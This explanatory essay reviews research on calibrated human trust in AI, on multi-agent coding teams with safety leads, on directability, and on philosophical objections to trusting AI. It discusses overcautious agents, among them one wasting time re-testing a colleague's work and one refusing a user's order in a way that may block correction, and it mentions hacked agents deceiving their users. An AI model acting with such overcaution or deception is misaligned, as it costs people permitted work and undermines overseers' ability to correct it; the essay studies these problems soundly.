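One of the eight programming agents was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program or found problems, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it simply made them more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

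Using the document and the safety lead together was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on news recommendations. A similar remedy worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, when an independent ethics lead was added to the team, its proposals scored better on ethics than a single agent's.

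The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedies. The researchers assigned the remedies, but they only observed the testing and fixing, which may have coincided with other differences between runs. Another Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts after seeing each run's result. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but knowing the result may still have influenced it. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

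The remedies also have a drawback, because on both programming tasks more safety necessarily meant achieving less of the business goal. A safety lead therefore makes a team more cautious whether or not its owner wants that. All the teams consisted of Claude models, with no people on them.

If Ruth gives the refund system to eight agents, a good record with one of them is weak evidence about the group, so she should test what they build together. She should also make one agent, or herself, responsible for making sure customers get the right refund, with permission to change any part of the code.

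## Is well-calibrated trust the right goal?

Most research on trust in AI assumes that people should trust an AI exactly as much as it deserves. Critics doubt that this improves decisions, that it makes sense when a decision has no right answer, and that it is enough for a team. Some philosophers deny that it is even possible to trust an AI.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

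Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, paid 72 online workers to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how common such an income was among people who shared each fact. After 20 practice rounds, they made 40 guesses. Each time, they guessed alone and then chose between their own answer and an AI's. Half of them also saw an accurate statement of the AI's confidence, such as that it was right 7 times out of 10 on similar people.

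Seeing the AI's confidence score made workers choose its answer more often when the score was above 80 percent. Workers who didn't see the score followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. The scores therefore brought people's reliance closer to the AI's accuracy from case to case, even when people had to decide without seeing the AI's answer. But the scores didn't significantly change how often the final answers were right.

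On their own, the workers were right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent. How much two such partners can gain from each other depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. The table shows three possibilities for 100 yes-or-no questions.

| How their mistakes overlap | Both wrong | They disagree | Best possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes all of the AI's mistakes and 10 more | 25 | 10 | 75 |
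| Their mistakes are independent | About 9 | About 42 | About 91 |
| They share no mistakes | 0 | 60 | 100 |

If the person makes all of the AI's mistakes, even perfect judgement about when to follow the AI can't beat always following it. In the other two cases there is something to gain, but only for someone who can tell whose answer to take. Let a be the AI's accuracy on a certain kind of case and h the person's. Choosing the more accurate partner for each kind of case, instead of always following the AI, improves accuracy by

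the average of max(0, h − a).

In the experiment, the AI was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, so confidence scores alone could not produce this gain. A worker could tell from a low score that the AI might well be wrong, but her own guess was no better. When the score was high, she and the AI usually agreed already. The National Academies committee quotes a 2021 review by Erin Chiou and John Lee (of Lee and See), which makes the general point that trust calibration does not matter if the performance of the person and the machine is highly correlated.

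The experiment was small, with 36 people in each half, so it could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also expect calibration to help more when the person knows things that the AI doesn't. They tried to create this situation by hiding marital status from one version of the AI and telling workers that they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference, but the AI without marital status was only one percentage point less accurate, so the workers' advantage was slight.

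Calibrated trust can also be useful when the person never knows better than the AI, as long as she can do something other than choose between her own answer and the AI's. Zhang's workers earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one, and they had to answer. If a wrong answer had cost 20 cents and they could have skipped questions, answering would have been worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80 percent. An accurate confidence score would then have saved them money even if they always took the AI's answer when they did respond. Likewise, if Ruth, the developer, and her coding agent are both unsure about a change to the refund code, she can postpone the release or ask someone who knows the old system.

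It can even be sensible to rely on an AI that does a task worse than the person would, because, as Chiou and John Lee point out, this frees the person for something more important. If Ruth gets 75 percent of small fixes right and the agent gets 70 percent, she may still do better to hand them over and spend the morning on a fault in the payment system.

Some disappointing results have causes other than shared mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told people that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. People got only 49.8 percent of the questions right after seeing the AI's answers, and 48.8 percent when they also saw explanations. If the AI did as well on these questions as on earlier ones, people could have gained about 26 percentage points by copying it. The surer they were of their first answer, the less often they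 adopted a conflicting one from the AI. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds that they would switch by about 42 percent.

So a person also needs an accurate view of herself. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites 2024 research that concluded people rely on AI appropriately only if their self-confidence is well calibrated. It adds that calibrating self-confidence can be as hard as calibrating trust. Even then, a person who has learned the right lesson about an AI may not act on it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) counts this as a separate way for calibration to fail.

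AI agents that judge their partners face a similar problem. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), an agent that grows more cautious after a partner fails may seem to calibrate its trust, yet choose safeguards whose downsides outweigh their benefits. If Ruth's agent spent an hour re-testing every change by Daniel because one had contained a spelling mistake, it would be responding to real evidence but wasting the team's time.

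### Decisions without a right answer

Every question in Zhang's experiment had a right answer, because the census recorded people's incomes. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many decisions for which people now consult an AI have no right answer. They imagine a hiker who comes to a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the AI about the distance, but that doesn't settle whether she decided well. She could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

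Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small-world and large-world problems. In a small world, people can list everything that might happen and the consequences. They may already know the probabilities, as with dice, or be able to find them out, as with a new coding agent that nobody has tested on small fixes. In a large world, people can't list all the possibilities or obtain the missing information, and they may not yet know what they want. Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds.

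Suppose Ruth asks her agent whether the shop should rewrite its whole refund system this year. Judging whether she trusts its advice to the right degree requires knowing whether the advice is correct, but the shop can take only one course and will never see how the other would have gone. Her goals would also have to stay the same. If the agent persuades her that speed matters more than caution, its advice to rewrite the system will suit her new goals, and her trust will look appropriate only because those goals changed. The options would have to be fixed too, but Ruth may weigh rewriting against waiting and never think of buying a refund service from another company.

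Following an AI is also only one way to deal with a hard decision. Benk and Sokol draw on Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who describe the strategies people choose for making decisions, such as adopting a rule, keeping to a routine, taking small steps or delegating. Calibrated trust helps Ruth judge whether the agent is good enough to delegate to, but not whether to delegate at all or, for example, rewrite one refund function first and see what breaks. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options, instead of only recommending an answer for them to accept or reject.

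Researchers could describe the hiker's decision more fully by adding the storm, the shelter and the option of waiting. They could then put a value on each outcome and use Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic framework to calculate how far she should rely on the AI. Benk and Sokol object that the framework assumes known values, rational updating and a best possible decision to compare with. It therefore works only after someone has settled what the problem is, which is the hardest part. They add that many experiments turn large-world problems into small ones, without saying so, so that researchers can score them.

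This seems right about what the framework can cover, but without the benchmark, nobody can say that the hiker trusted the AI too much, because there is no level that her trust should have had. Benk and Sokol also reject a conclusion by Jessica Hullman and others that studies without such a benchmark can do little more than describe what people do. But a study that calls people's reliance excessive does need some standard, even if that standard doesn't cover the whole decision. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well it reflects the person's goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hike a success, however sound the reasoning behind it. Their paper argues for this approach but includes no experiment showing that help with goals and strategies leads to better decisions.

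Part of a large-world decision can still be a small-world problem. The hiker can't check whether the left path is "best", but she can check whether the AI measures distances correctly. Ruth can't score the agent's advice about the rewrite, but she can compare its past time estimates with how long the jobs took. If jobs have usually taken twice as long as it estimated, she should double its estimate for the rewrite, though its record won't help her judge how much a faster refund system is worth to the shop. In terms of warranted trust, she can trust the agent to keep some contracts while leaving open whether its overall advice is good. Benk and Sokol could accept this, since they object to calibration as a general-purpose aim and don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

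### The power to direct and correct

Trust that is too high or too low is only one way people and AI can work badly together. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists it alongside mental overload, gaps in accountability, loss of skills, conflicting goals and anxiety about AI. Suppose Ruth knows exactly how often her agent fails on refund code but can only accept or reject the finished work. Her trust is accurate, but a colleague who can interrupt the agent to explain an odd rounding rule will get better code.

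The National Academies committee recommends research on this power, which it calls directability. It takes the term from Johnson and Bradshaw, who study how teammates depend on one another. They define it as a teammate's ability to influence others and be influenced by them. The committee thinks designers need to provide directability as well as explanations. Explanations are impossible in some teams, such as a person and a working dog, who share neither a language nor a mental model but can each respond to what the other does.

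Responsivity is a broader idea, which Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee define in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They propose five working criteria. A responsive agent has what it needs for the task and gives timely warning when it doesn't. It learns its partner's needs and notices when that partner has missed something. It makes clear who is doing what, keeps track of changes in its surroundings, and puts the team's shared goals ahead of one member's own. They point out that a fast answer can do harm if it interrupts at the wrong moment, which measuring speed or accuracy would not reveal.

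There is little direct evidence yet that responsivity makes teams better. Chiou and Jessica Lee checked their criteria against earlier studies, from a search that returned 2,981 titles, and found substantial support for each. But they knew of no instrument for measuring responsivity in machines and were still developing one. Slides from 2025, *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, describe later work on such a measure and note that existing trust questionnaires were made for people supervising a machine in a single context. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that much research on trust in robots relied on scripted behaviour, simulations or robots that a person secretly controlled. These older experiments are of limited use here because a scripted robot can't show how trust develops when a robot adapts by itself.

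Accurate trust also can't resolve a conflict of goals. The National Academies committee distinguishes coordination, the timing and arrangement of joint work, from cooperation, in which teammates negotiate when their goals differ. Suppose an agent is working through a list of jobs for Daniel, and Ruth is stuck on a fault. The agent could explain the fault in ten minutes and save her an hour, but if it has been told to consider only Daniel's jobs, it won't help. Ruth may predict this perfectly, and the team still loses 50 minutes. She needs a way to get the agent's priorities changed. The committee suggests that researchers measure trust partly by such cooperation, because helping a teammate to one's own disadvantage is known to strengthen trust.

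Requiring shared goals can conflict with requiring directability. Suppose Ruth tells the agent to skip a security check so that she can meet a deadline. If the shop requires the check, an agent that puts shared goals first should refuse. But if the agent has misunderstood what the shop requires, the same refusal prevents Ruth from correcting it. The committee mentions HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a reason not to take shared goals for granted. Responsivity doesn't replace warranted trust, because Ruth still needs accurate beliefs about what the agent knows and intends in order to tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one.

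People who can correct an agent also do harm if they step in at the wrong times. Suppose the agent alone gets 70 of 100 jobs right. When Ruth steps in, she saves any job that is going wrong but spoils half of those that are going well. If she steps in on half of the jobs at random, she saves 15 and spoils 17.5 on average, so the team does slightly worse than if she had done nothing. If she instead spots 80 percent of the failing jobs and steps in on only 20 percent of the good ones, she saves 24 and spoils 7, and the team gets 87 right.

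The committee points out that someone may have hacked the agent, a danger that neither calibration nor correction is designed to handle. The agent's past record would then be a poor guide to its next action, and its responses to Ruth might be part of the attack. The committee offers the working hypothesis that active suspicion is a different mode of thinking from looking for reasons to trust, and that people may switch between the two.

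### Relying on an AI without trusting it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about what the factor is. For Annette Baier, it is the other party's goodwill. When things go wrong, people feel betrayed by someone they trusted but only disappointed by something they merely relied on, so their reaction is a sign of whether the extra factor was present. Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. In her example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work. Others may come to rely on the extra sandwiches, but he betrays nobody by turning up without any, because he never committed to bringing them.

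Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes from accounts like these that people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. He grants that people can be confident in an AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. He calls an account of trust that requires nothing more the rational account, and argues that it describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and depend on it, but few people would say that the women trust him. Trust also requires that the other party either is moved by someone counting on it or is answerable for what it ought to do. Ryan argues that an AI meets neither condition, because it has no feelings that could move it and nobody can hold it morally responsible.

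Ryan wrote about the narrow AI of 2020, but his argument isn't about competence, so the far greater capability of today's agents doesn't refute it. He also has a practical worry that if people call an AI trustworthy and it then causes harm, they may blame the AI instead of the company that built it. He says users of an auction site such as eBay rely on the software but trust the company and its staff.

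In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend trust in AI on the view that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations. They argue that this can apply to AI because anything with a function has something like obligations. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and in the same sense a diagnostic AI ought to detect cancer. People can therefore predict that the AI will detect cancer and also hold that it should. The colleague with the sandwiches supports only the prediction. This view does not require goodwill, though goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness, as *Beyond the algorithm* points out.

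Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily talk of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old wreck, and that a view like Ryan's implies this is a mistake. They also argue that patients may refuse to rely on a superior diagnostic AI if they don't trust it. That is a reason to want people to trust such an AI, but it doesn't show that "trust" is the right name for their attitude. The argument from functions is also incomplete. A failing heart isn't doing what it should, yet nobody thinks it has wronged its owner. A norm of this kind lets us call a thing defective, which is a much weaker charge than treachery.

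The argument from functions also allows an AI to be both trustworthy and harmful. Critics of Kelp and Simion cited a video site's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching and which may spread conspiracy theories in the process. Kelp and Simion accept that the system could be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching, but add that this does not show whether it is trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories. Jacovi and colleagues' contracts likewise separate trustworthiness at one task from trustworthiness at another.

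One compromise, which Kelp and Simion attribute to the philosopher Fei Song, is to trust the whole network of people and machines that an AI belongs to, provided that the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every part works as it should. *Trust in Medical AI* offers a different compromise. It distinguishes trust between people from trust between people and AI, but holds that both share a core of reliance, ethical principles and exposure to risk.

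### Replacing "trust" with "reliance"

Much of the disagreement is about the word "trust". Researchers on automation use it for the attitude that Ryan calls reliance. If he is right and researchers stop using the word for AI, Ruth can still expect her agent to succeed more or less often than it does, and her expectation can still depend on its real success rate or, like Daniel's, on its fluent summaries. The definitions of appropriate and warranted trust therefore still work with "expectation" in place of "trust" and "reliability" in place of "trustworthiness". Measures of whether people follow an AI in the right cases don't need to change, because they already measure reliance. The aim of human factors research might not change either, since, as Ventura and colleagues write, its main objective has long been appropriate reliance and not trust.

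But "reliance" can't name both what people do and what they expect. Researchers need a separate word for each to explain why the two sometimes differ, as when Ruth merges code she doubts because she has a deadline to meet. In Lee and See's account, what people expect is part of an attitude that guides reliance when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand fully. Researchers could call this attitude "confidence", as long as nobody confused it with the AI's own confidence in its answers.

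Betrayal and blame would then apply only to people and organisations. Suppose the agent's maker had promised to announce every update, then quietly released the one that made the agent fail more often. Daniel could complain that the maker had betrayed his trust, but his only complaint about the agent would be that it had become worse. This distinction would also affect the idea of trust in a whole team. Ruth can trust Daniel to tell her when he hasn't read a change, because he can make a commitment and answer for breaking it. A questionnaire that averages this trust with her expectation that the agent's code will work combines two different things in a single team score.
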